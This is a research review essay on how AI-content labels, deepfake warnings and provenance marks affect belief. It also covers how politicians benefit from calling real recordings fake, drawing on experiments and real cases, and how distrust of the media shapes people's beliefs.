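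Labelling some posts may not always make people believe unlabelled ones more. Clayton and colleagues' tags on false headlines had no such effect, and neither did AI labels on headlines in an earlier study. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images may work differently from headlines, or that people assumed the platform had labelled every false post. Their study also avoided posts with a clear political slant, so it can't show whether people take labels more seriously on posts they dislike.

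### Missing labels and mistaken ones

Another group in the same experiment saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Some AI images had no label, and some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI-made. With a third of the AI images unlabelled, participants were worse at rejecting the false claims that came with AI images. Wrongly labelling human-made images seemed to make people doubt the accompanying claims, but the difference was too small to be sure of.

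Platforms often fail to label AI content. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded AI content that carried standard markers of its origin. The platforms labelled only 61% of it. Only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in sensitive contexts on these platforms had a label. A viewer there who takes a missing label as a sign of authenticity will often be wrong.

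People already suspect that labels on AI images are unreliable, but their suspicions are not very accurate. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, 67% of participants who saw only correct labels said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there were none. About three-quarters of the participants who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms. In the researchers' earlier discussions with 18 people, half worried more about unlabelled fakes than about mislabelled photographs. One group, however, realised that a mistaken label on a historical photograph could lead people to question events such as the Holocaust.

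### Remembering which videos were fake

A label can help in the long run only if people remember it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people 51 short clips of Joe Biden, some real and some deepfakes, each with a correct label underneath. At the end of the session, participants read the statements from the clips and tried to recall how each had been labelled. They correctly recalled the labels for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

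Such accurate memory is encouraging, but the experiment had no group that watched the clips without labels, so participants may have worked out some answers from the statements themselves. In one deepfake, Biden appeared to say that nobody in the United States should own anything other than a musket, and most participants found that hard to believe. Those who found the fabricated statements more believable were also worse at telling real clips from fake ones. Participants erred more often toward doubt, misremembering about 16% of the real clips as fake and 6% of the fakes as real.

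If the title's claim about people who dislike the speaker is right, distrust of a politician may make people more careful. Tenhundfeld and colleagues argue that people examine a message more closely when they don't trust its source. In one of their analyses, people who disliked Biden remembered the deepfakes better. But the researchers arrived at that analysis by searching through a long list of possible predictors, and it showed no such advantage for the real clips. When they compared d' directly, it didn't differ significantly by party or by opinion of Biden. Republicans also found the fabricated statements more believable than Democrats did, as one would expect if people judge a quotation by what they already think of the speaker.

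### Knowing that a video is fake and still using it

People may remember a label perfectly and still not act on it. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky report three experiments on what people conclude from a video after learning that it's fake.

The first two used a fictional official, John Carter, who appeared to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The deepfake put one actor's face on another's body. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words, so viewers had no evidence to judge by. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say".

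In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after a warning that this particular video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". They gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, while the 100 people who saw the control version gave him −0.40. Fifty-two of the 75 agreed that the video was a deepfake, and their average rating was also 0.87. More than half of them explained their verdict by citing what Carter said in the video.

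The second experiment, with 275 participants, added a real version of the confession and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the average guilt ratings. The average among viewers of the control version was −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed much, but not all, of the deepfake's influence. People who were wrongly told that the genuine confession was a deepfake also tended to believe the warning, and they rated Carter as less guilty than people who saw the confession without a warning. The general warning lowered guilt ratings almost as much as the specific one, even though it didn't make people more likely to say that the video was fake. They seem to have trusted the video less as evidence without deciding whether it was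 genuine.

The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The specific warning lowered the average guilt rating for the deepfake to 1.04, compared with 2.00 for the real video without a warning. Half of the 30 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude she had eaten the meat. This time the mistaken warning had no clear effect on people who saw the real video.

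Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that transparency can't entirely cancel a deepfake's influence. That is probably right, but some of the remaining influence could be reasonable. The people they counted as believing the warning included those who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who is 60% sure that a confession is fake still thinks there is a 40% chance that it's real, and should be somewhat more suspicious of Carter than someone who heard no confession. Many people also seem to have checked the warning against what they saw in the video, since they cited the video's defects more often than the warning when explaining their answer.

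A bigger difficulty is that Carter is fictional, and participants knew about him only from the story and the video. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as film viewers accept that a character is guilty although an actor plays the part. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Work on real politicians points the same way. In the American and Dutch experiment on political deepfakes described earlier, viewers found the altered videos far less believable than genuine articles, according to PsyPost, yet the politicians' reputations still suffered. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, published in 2026, examines a deepfake in which a witness accuses someone else of a crime, and reports that giving people extra reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective. Better detection by people or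 platforms therefore solves only part of the problem, because a person can correctly call a video fake and still think worse of whoever is in it.

### Marking what is authentic

A platform can mark genuine material instead of fakes. The main technical standard for this, C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, showing which camera or program produced it and any later edits. YouTube uses such records to add the note "Captured with a camera" to some videos. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend marking more genuine material because their participants, like those in most experiments on news, leaned toward disbelief even without labels.

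A signed record is better evidence than a label that depends on the uploader's honesty, but screenshots remove it, and so do platforms that don't support the standard. The record also proves where a file came from but not that its caption is true. If viewers came to rely on these records as heavily as participants relied on AI labels, they might start to doubt genuine footage from phones that don't add them.

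LeeYouk tested a more detailed kind of disclosure. In a prototype social media feed, creators could state which parts of an image they had made with AI, which tools they had used and why, and could attach the original photograph. Viewers could see this information and the creator's record of past disclosures, and could blur the AI-generated parts. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried the feed with images about the conflict between the United States and Iran.

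Viewers used the disclosures to judge how trustworthy a creator was, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the image showed. This distinction is sensible, because a creator can be completely honest about having used AI to illustrate an air strike that never happened. Participants in the label experiment often failed to make it. But the study had only 15 viewers and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show that detailed disclosure improves judgement.

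Detailed disclosure may also put readers off. LeeYouk cites research in which detailed disclosures about AI in news articles led readers to check sources more often but also reduced their trust and their willingness to subscribe. One creator interviewed before the main study had not disclosed small AI edits, fearing that people would see a label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. A system of voluntary disclosure will miss many AI images if honest creators expect labels to lose them readers.

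### Less trust but more visits

Readers who can't tell whether a picture is real can still choose an outlet to check it for them. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested whether awareness of fakes leads people to turn to a newspaper they trust. They worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily that employs one of the four researchers.

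In February and March 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's online readers took a short quiz, which *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) describes as part of the newspaper's routine surveys. Half of them saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which pictures were AI-generated. They got 28% right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers. The other half saw similar pairs of real pictures and got 88% right when asked which countries they came from.

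The AI quiz made people more concerned about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in every outlet and platform the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.1 standard deviations overall, according to the working paper by Campante and colleagues. Yet over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the control group. Five months later, they were about 1 percentage point more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations.

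Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable. A good newspaper can check pictures before printing them, so its reliability falls less than its competitors' does. Readers trust it slightly less than before, but it becomes more valuable compared with the alternatives.

The trust ratings fit this model, though the changes are tiny. On a scale from 0 to 3, the control group gave *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 2.91, Instagram 0.76 and X 0.25. The AI quiz lowered the newspaper's rating by about 0.02, or less than 1%, Instagram's by about 6% and X's by about 12%. Readers who took the quiz doubted everything a little more but still trusted some sources far more than others, so they kept the information that a person loses by distrusting all media equally.

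Because these results are averages, the readers who lost trust may not be the same ones who visited more often. The quiz might also have worked as an advertisement, because it came from the newspaper and showed that its staff took fakes seriously. The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. People did not visit more just to take other surveys or to read about AI, and control participants who found their own quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy.

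The effects on visits and attitudes also faded. By the third week, the increase in visits was too small to distinguish from chance. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no remaining effect on concern or trust. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer, possibly because keeping a subscription requires no further decision. The registration for a second trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, describes a test in September 2025 in which the newspaper offered about 150,000 subscribers specially made articles about deepfakes.

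The researchers also did not measure whether these readers ended up with more accurate beliefs. It seems likely that they did if the extra visits replaced time on less reliable sites, but the researchers could track people only on the newspaper's pages. The additional reading was mostly about politics and economics, not sport, which suggests that people wanted dependable information and not just entertainment.

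The people in this experiment already trusted the newspaper. About 94% were subscribers, and almost all gave it close to the highest possible rating. Among those the researchers tracked, the quiz increased visits by heavy readers and made no difference to light readers. People who think all media are equally dishonest have no trusted newspaper to go back to, and a quiz sent mainly to subscribers would reach very few of them.

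## When real recordings are dismissed as fake

Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend exists only if audiences reward people who call true evidence fake. The warning that Ternovski and colleagues tested made viewers doubt a real clip of Mitt Romney, but Romney wasn't asking anyone to doubt it, so the result doesn't show whether denying the clip would have helped him.

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno were the first to test the liar's dividend directly. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants learned of a politician's real scandal, and most then read a statement in which the politician falsely called it fake.

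### Sowing doubt and rallying supporters

The researchers proposed two ways such a claim could work. The first, which they called informational uncertainty, is to remind people that so much is fake that nobody can be sure of anything. In 2017, for example, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. This strategy should work on people who want to be accurate but can't check the facts, and the researchers expected it to work best on independents.

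The other way, oppositional rallying, is to blame one's enemies. When recordings emerged of the American mayor Jim Fouts insulting women and Black people, he called them "phony, engineered tapes" and accused his opponents of trying to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Experts had confirmed that the tapes were real. The researchers expected such claims to work through motivated reasoning, mostly within the politician's own party, because they give supporters a reason to keep supporting the politician. They thought strong opponents might punish the politician for making them.

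Each participant learned about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who no longer held or sought office. Two were Democrats (Jesse Jackson and John Murtha) and two were Republicans (Tim James and Todd Akin). Some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or a claim of fakery that the researchers wrote in his name, using one of the two strategies. Finally, participants rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to him.

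The table shows how much the claims raised this combined measure of support, in standard deviations, compared with no response.

| Scandal | Sowing uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

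With text, both strategies helped the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of fakery. Only one of the four tests with video showed a gain.

The excuse worked best where no recording was involved, although Chesney and Citron had worried mainly about deepfakes. People may find video harder to dismiss, but the excuses also differed. After a transcript, the politician only had to deny the story. After a video, he had to claim that somebody had gone to the trouble of faking it, which may sound less likely.

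Nobody knows why rallying worked against video in November 2022 but not in February 2021. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The researchers had also recruited participants through a different survey company. According to the *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*, 96% of the later participants passed both attention checks, compared with 44% of the earlier ones, and 12% were Republicans, compared with 28%. One positive result out of four, with this many possible explanations, is weak evidence that calling a video a deepfake had begun to work.

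Comparing claims of fakery with silence probably makes the claims look more effective than they would be in practice. Participants who saw no response had heard only the accusation, while those who saw a claim of fakery read it immediately after the accusation. Real denials often come later and compete with reporters' replies.

### The politician's own side and the other side

The partisan results test selective disbelief only indirectly, because they measure support for the politician, not belief in the scandal. For scandals reported in text, the rallying claim raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17, still a clear gain, among people from the other party.

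Neither motivated reasoning nor uncertainty explains all of the results. If motivated reasoning did, the other party's voters would have ignored the claim or held it against the politician, since they had no wish to see him cleared. Under the uncertainty explanation, party should have made little difference, and independents should have responded most to the claim designed to sow uncertainty, but they responded to it no more than the politician's own side did. The partisan difference for rallying was fairly uncertain, because it was statistically significant in the full sample but not in the smaller group that passed the attention checks.

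A denial can also persuade one side more than the other for reasons unrelated to what either side wants to believe. Suppose everyone is initially 80% sure that a scandal is true and assumes that the politician would certainly deny it if he were innocent. Members of his party think there is a 50% chance he would deny it if he were guilty, while his opponents think the chance is 90%. By Bayes' rule, his denial lowers belief in the scandal to 67% in his own party and to 78% among his opponents. Belief falls in both groups, but further in his own party, as in the experiments.

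The averages also leave out a difference that is important to politicians. For three experiments with text scandals, the supporting material gives the full range of answers to the statement "I would support the politician." The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed and, for the other party, the share who strongly disagreed.

| Participants and answer | Experiment | No response | Sowing uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
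|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, would support | First | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| | Fourth | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| | Fifth | 31% | 40% | 49% |
| Other party, would support | First | 26% | 21% | 24% |
| | Fourth | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| | Fifth | 23% | 17% | 23% |
| Other party, strongly disagreed | First | 39% | 24% | 26% |
| | Fourth | 72% | 55% | 59% |
| | Fifth | 42% | 31% | 28% |

In his own party, the claims raised the share of supporters by 8 to 18 percentage points. In the other party, they barely changed that share, and sometimes lowered it, but they cut strong opposition by about 12 to 16 points. Each percentage comes from only about 100 to 260 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is the same in all three experiments. A politician who lies in this way may therefore raise some doubt in both parties but gain nearly all his new supporters from his own.

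### More support without less belief

Chesney and Citron assumed that the liar's dividend arises because people stop believing the evidence is real and so forgive the politician. The experiments only partly support this. In the first, second and fourth, claims of fakery made people more supportive of the politician but had no clear effect on whether they believed the scandal.

The wording may have caused this, because participants had rated statements such as "I believe the story about the politician", and after reading a denial, some may have been unsure which story this meant. In the fifth experiment, the researchers instead quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had really made it. Of the people who saw no response, 44% believed that he had, compared with 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the rallying claim. People who saw either claim were also more likely to be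 undecided. The two strategies reduced belief about equally, although the researchers had expected mainly the uncertainty claim to do so.

The clearer question deserves more weight, but it appeared in only one experiment, which used only text. The experiment also doesn't show that disbelief caused the rise in support. People who believed the politician's excuse were more likely to support him, but they may have believed it because they already liked him. Voters might also reward a politician for fighting back, or for sharing their low opinion of the press, while still being fairly sure that he said what the story reported. Better skills at spotting fakes would not change those voters' minds, because they would not have misjudged the evidence.

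The third experiment, with 2,996 people, tested whether mentioning fakery at all helps. Everyone read a written account of a scandal, followed by an apology, a plain denial or a claim of fakery designed to sow uncertainty. The claim of fakery earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, while the plain denial did not clearly beat it. But the claim of fakery and the plain denial differed by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

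This leaves a gap in the case for the liar's dividend. Chesney and Citron predicted that calling real recordings fake would become more useful as people learned more about fakes. If a plain "I never said it" works as well as "it's fake news", politicians may be benefiting from lying just as they did before. But awareness of fakes may also have made plain denials more believable, as the researchers pointed out. Testing this would require varying both how much people know about fakes and what the politician says.

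Compared with silence, claims of fakery did not significantly change trust in the media in any of the four experiments that tested this. Trust was already low, which may partly explain the result. Only 23% to 33% of people who saw no response said they trusted the media. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of fakery than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporters were right. So one false claim can help a politician without reducing people's general trust in the news, though the researchers did not test the effect of repeated claims.

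In the second experiment, the gain in support disappeared among participants who also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty claim had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, an effect of borderline statistical significance.

### A German experiment with real video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), thought it too early to conclude that video protects against such lies, because half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. They therefore showed clips of American politicians to Germans, who were unlikely to have seen them.

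In early 2024, each of the experiment's 182 participants watched a real speech by either Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Both politicians slurred their words and paused. Participants were asked to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a fictitious statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

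| Rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Phelan's video manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Comey's video manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by about 1.2 points, or roughly one standard deviation. With text, the American researchers had found an advantage over an apology about a tenth as large. The claim also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated, but the average viewer of Comey's video went only from mild belief that it was real to uncertainty (a rating of 4 meant "undecided").

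The study compared the lie with an apology, which probably explains much of the large effect on leadership ratings. The videos showed slurred speech, which doesn't prove drinking, but in the apology the politician admitted to it. A politician who admits to being drunk at work will seem less capable than one who doesn't. Without a third group that saw no response, nobody can tell how much the lie helped and how much the apology hurt. Grohmann and colleagues defended the comparison by saying that apologising was the usual response to video evidence before deepfakes existed, and they suggested adding a group with no response in future.

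Their own analysis supports this reading. They estimated that the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point effect on leadership ratings, or about a sixth. The damage done by a confession is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. The estimate is uncertain, since people may have called the video manipulated partly because they had already decided that the politician was competent.

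The participants also differed from the voters a lying politician would normally face. Almost 63% were students, their average age was 30, and the researchers had recruited them through social media and a survey-sharing site. They knew nothing about either politician and had no stake in either one's career. They therefore had no partisan motives, so the experiment can't test selective disbelief. They also lacked what voters normally know about a politician's character and habits, so a careful person might reasonably give some weight to the politician's own account.

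The effect on the manipulation ratings is more informative than the effect on leadership. It shows that falsely calling a genuine video fake can make people doubt it more, at least when they don't know the person in it and the alternative is a confession. The American experiments remain better evidence on whether the lie wins political support, because they were far larger and most of them compared the claim with silence. Neither team tested people who had seen what the video generators of 2025 and 2026 can do, and those people may find a claim of fakery much more plausible.

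### Partisan doubt about genuine clips

People may dismiss a real recording of a politician before the politician has responded to it. In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger asked Americans to pick out the deepfakes from a feed of eight political news videos. Participants often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025).

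Washington University in St. Louis' account of the research, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, gives two examples of real clips that some viewers doubted. In one, an open microphone caught Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election. Half of Republicans believed the clip was authentic, compared with 20% of Democrats. In the other, Donald Trump urged Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans believed it was authentic, compared with 58% of Democrats. Democrats were thus more likely than Republicans to doubt both a clip that embarrassed their own side and one that flattered the other.

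Partisans differed more over authentic videos than over deepfakes, so a politician who falsely calls a real recording fake may find supporters already inclined to doubt it. The gaps over authentic videos were large, at 30 and 23 percentage points, even though no politician had claimed the clips were fake.

Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, attributed the gaps to partisan motivated reasoning. But prior beliefs could also explain the gaps, since a Democrat who considers Obama honest, or Trump careless about the virus, would find these clips out of character. Republicans may also have been more likely to remember the Obama clip from earlier news coverage.

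The same experiment suggests another advantage for liars. The more sensational a deepfake was, the more easily people recognised it. They identified a fake of Trump announcing his resignation 89% of the time, but a fake of Hillary Clinton making an ordinary remark about her opponent's tax plan only 21% of the time. People seem to have judged the videos largely by whether the event sounded likely. This helps them spot outrageous fakes, but it would also lead them to doubt a genuine recording of something outrageous, which is the kind a politician most needs to discredit.

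*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, a newer experiment, found similar doubts about pictures. Its 1,800 participants judged political images from social media, half of them real photographs and half AI-generated, with equal numbers favouring each American party. Participants called 59% of the images AI-generated. They recognised 82% of the AI images but only 64% of the real photographs, and they often misjudged real photographs that clashed with their politics. In signal detection terms, these averages give a d' of about 1.27 and a c of about 0.27, so people had real skill at telling the two kinds of image apart but leaned toward calling images AI-generated.

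### False claims and false suspicions in Sudan

Outside experiments, people may not believe a politician who claims that a real recording is fake. In July 2023, a few months after war broke out in Sudan, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him and two colleagues was made with AI. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) describes the recording as authentic, citing later investigations. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X and found that about 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it.

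The most common reason people gave for believing the recording was that AI could not have made it. They pointed to inside jokes, local slang and voices talking over each other. Others said that his bad reputation made his denial worthless, or that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake. The argument about what AI could not do was good evidence in 2023, but it weakens as voice generators improve.

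Mohamed also studied replies to a fake recording. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared audio in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that AI had generated it. About 82% of the 106 replies studied expressed distrust, but only about 10% of the reasons given had to do with AI. People mostly attacked the presenter's motives, and some accepted the recording as real but defended what the general seemed to be saying. Those who rejected it because of the presenter's motives were right that it was fake, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording from the same presenter.

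A third case had more serious effects on belief. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumour that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who led the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any evidence of him alive was fake. Beam Reports later surveyed people about it. Of the 378 who had seen a video of him after hearing that he was dead, 47% either disbelieved the video or weren't sure of it. A third of all respondents said the news of his death had made them happy.

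This looks like motivated reasoning, which is how Mohamed interprets it. Many Sudanese had suffered under Hemedti's forces or hoped that his death would end the war. But people who already believed the rumour had a reason to doubt the video whether or not they wanted him dead, and the survey figures don't separate these two explanations. The contrast with Ardol suggests that a claim of fakery needs an audience willing to believe it. Most of the people who replied to Ardol's claim disliked him, while many people were glad to hear the claim about Hemedti.

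Replies on X are a poor measure of public opinion. The most-liked replies show what a vocal crowd approved of, and Ardol's critics may have been far more eager to reply than anyone he persuaded. Mohamed acknowledges that comments do not directly show whether people trust a recording, and that sorting them required a good deal of interpretation.

### Suspicion during the invasion of Ukraine

Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes from the first seven months of 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Deepfakes did circulate, including one of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering that hackers placed on a Ukrainian news website. But the researchers counted 60 tweets that called real material fake and only 11 that correctly exposed a deepfake.

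A frequent target was a genuine video in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the recording caused the effect, but people took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding and that a deepfake had replaced him. Another 85 tweets expressed a more general loss of trust in footage from the war. Some people even doubted Ukraine's real evidence because its government had openly published artificial videos to explain the war, so they reasoned that it could fake other things too.

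The figures of 60 and 11 don't measure how often people wrongly dismiss real footage. Twomey and colleagues searched for tweets containing the word "deepfake", so they missed everyone who believed a real video and everyone who fell for a fake. They also couldn't always tell whether a tweet was a joke or whether its author was spreading doubt on purpose. The study does show that people used deepfakes as a reason to reject real evidence from a war.

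### A window and a sixth finger

On September 2, 2025, reporters asked President Trump about a video of something falling from a White House window. He said it was probably AI, according to TIME's *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (2025). Hours earlier, the White House had seemed to confirm that the video was real, telling news outlets that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance, The Durango Herald reported. Trump insisted that the windows were sealed and too heavy to open easily. He also said, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

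That remark describes the liar's dividend well, though Trump had little to gain from calling this video fake, because a contractor throwing something out of a window is hardly a scandal. He may also have sincerely believed it was fake. But the episode shows how easy the excuse has become, since he could use it without any evidence of tampering and after his own staff had given an ordinary explanation.

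In March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held his first press conference since the United States and Israel had attacked Iran. People online shared a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers on one hand, and took this as a sign that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, looked more closely and counted five on each hand. Several news outlets had also reported on the briefing.

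Extra fingers had once been a useful sign of AI generation, but these people looked for them in a misleading frame of a real video, much as others had done with Putin and the microphone. Grok, the chatbot built into X, then told users the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site.

Netanyahu's team released more videos to prove that he was alive, and people called those fake too. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the episode showed that the risk of AI disinformation "cuts both ways", according to Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026). Citizen Lab had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Someone who knew about that campaign had reason to be more careful with videos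 from Israeli sources, but no reason to ignore independent reports that the press conference had taken place. Another video could do little to convince people who had stopped trusting those reports as well.

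## What people who distrust the media believe instead

The doubt that researchers create with a warning can disappear within a week, but some people have distrusted the news for years. They still have opinions on whether unemployment is rising or a vaccine is safe, and if these don't come from the news, they must come from somewhere else.

### Party loyalty in place of news

Ladd (2011), in *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters*, found that Americans who distrust the media are more resistant to new information about the state of the country. Their views depend more on what they already believed and which party they support.

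Ladd (2012) found that party made more difference to the views of people who distrusted the media, using the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey of voters. People usually think the country is doing better when their own party holds the presidency. In 2004, under George W. Bush, Democrats and Republicans who distrusted the media disagreed more about the past year's economy, unemployment and inflation than those who trusted it. In 2000 the survey asked how conditions had changed over Bill Clinton's eight years in office, and party again made more difference among the distrustful on every subject except crime. Party also made more difference to how the distrustful voted in the 2004 presidential election.

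Ladd concluded that distrust of the media makes people's beliefs more partisan and less responsive to events. Strong partisans might also come to distrust any news that contradicts them, but Ladd concluded that this could not explain the whole pattern. He used an experiment and panel data, which come from interviewing the same people more than once. With panel data, a researcher can check whether people who distrusted the media at the start later changed their minds less than others who began with similar views.

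A Bayesian who distrusted the news would also rely more on prior beliefs, so the pattern doesn't show that these people were reasoning badly. They may not have been less accurate either, since people who trust the news could all agree on something false. But party membership is a poor guide to the inflation rate, and someone who ignores the news has few better ways to estimate it.

By 2010, Ladd wrote in The American Prospect, people who saw "a lot" of political bias in news coverage were also considerably more likely than others to choose sources that suited their politics. A decade earlier, party had made little difference to which news people watched, even among those dissatisfied with the media.

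Many people who tell a pollster that they distrust "the media" may mean only the mainstream media. Someone who dismisses the television networks but believes a partisan website doesn't distrust the media in general. That person's opinions may come from the website rather than from prior beliefs, but the two sources would look the same in Ladd's comparison of Democrats and Republicans.

Distrust of the media may come from politicians. *Why Americans Hate the Media and How It Matters* links its growth to fiercer political competition, and a later review, *Sowing Distrust of the News Media as an Electoral Strategy*, says criticism by politicians and pundits is probably its largest source. The review adds that trust is now low among supporters of every party but much lower among Republicans. A politician who tells supporters not to believe journalists usually also tells them what to think about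 the economy, so listening to the same politician could produce both distrust and partisan beliefs.

Distrust has not led most Americans to abandon established news. Shin (2026) reports in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* that traditional media are still the leading source of political information, while social media are growing and AI tools are beginning to appear. National totals like these don't show whether the people moving to newer sources are those who distrust traditional media.

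### Skepticism and cynicism

Researchers who study trust in the media distinguish skepticism from cynicism. A skeptic accepts a report only once the evidence is good enough. A cynic assumes journalists are lying or serving somebody's interests, so further evidence from them makes no difference. If a newspaper published the original file of the mayor's recording and named the person who made it, the skeptic would become more confident that it was real. The cynic would say the newspaper had faked the file and the name too.

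Skeptics and cynics might both tell a pollster that they have little trust in the media, so the usual survey question can't separate them, but their behaviour might. German readers acted like skeptics when, after a quiz about AI pictures, they trusted their newspaper slightly less but visited it more. Ladd's distrustful respondents seem closer to cynics because news changed their views less, though his surveys didn't test whether better evidence would have persuaded them.

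### Treating experts and amateurs alike

Cynicism about journalists can be part of a conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events as the result of secret plots by powerful groups. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with broad statements, such as "There are secret organizations that have a great influence on political decisions." Because these statements aren't about particular events, a person can score high without believing any famous conspiracy theory.

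Other researchers ask about specific theories instead, often very implausible ones. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* argues that this choice skews the results, because people who believe absurd theories can be expected to reason poorly. But some suspicions of a plot turn out to be right. In *Dead and alive*, Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) give the example of Richard Nixon's involvement in the burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters, which seemed an outlandish theory at first.

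The psychologists Roland Imhoff, Pia Lamberty and Olivier Klein studied whom people with a strong conspiracy mentality believe about events they didn't witness. They surveyed 275 people and ran three experiments with 884 people in the United States and Germany, according to Dolan (2018) in *People with a conspiracy mentality show less of a bias*. Participants judged accounts of the two world wars from sources with more or less authority, such as a professional historian and an amateur.

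People low in conspiracy mentality found the professional much more credible than the amateur, while people high in it found the two about equally credible. The researchers had expected the latter group to favour the amateur, but Imhoff told Dolan that "they just ignore source characteristics", so they trust a blog as much as an Oxford scholar. It is less certain whether the gap closed only because trust in the professional fell. Dolan reports that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality trusted experts less but did not trust amateurs more, whereas the researchers have reported elsewhere that powerless sources also gained credibility.

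Ignoring a source's status is different from being credulous, or too ready to believe what one hears. Suppose a historian is right about wartime documents 90% of the time and a blogger 60% of the time, and they disagree about whether an order is genuine. A reader who starts with no opinion, knows these figures and treats the two as independent should be about 86% sure that the historian is right. If she gives them equal weight instead, their claims cancel out and she stays at 50%. This is true whether she thinks both are usually right or both are barely better than a coin toss, so even a reader who is very hard to persuade may treat them alike.

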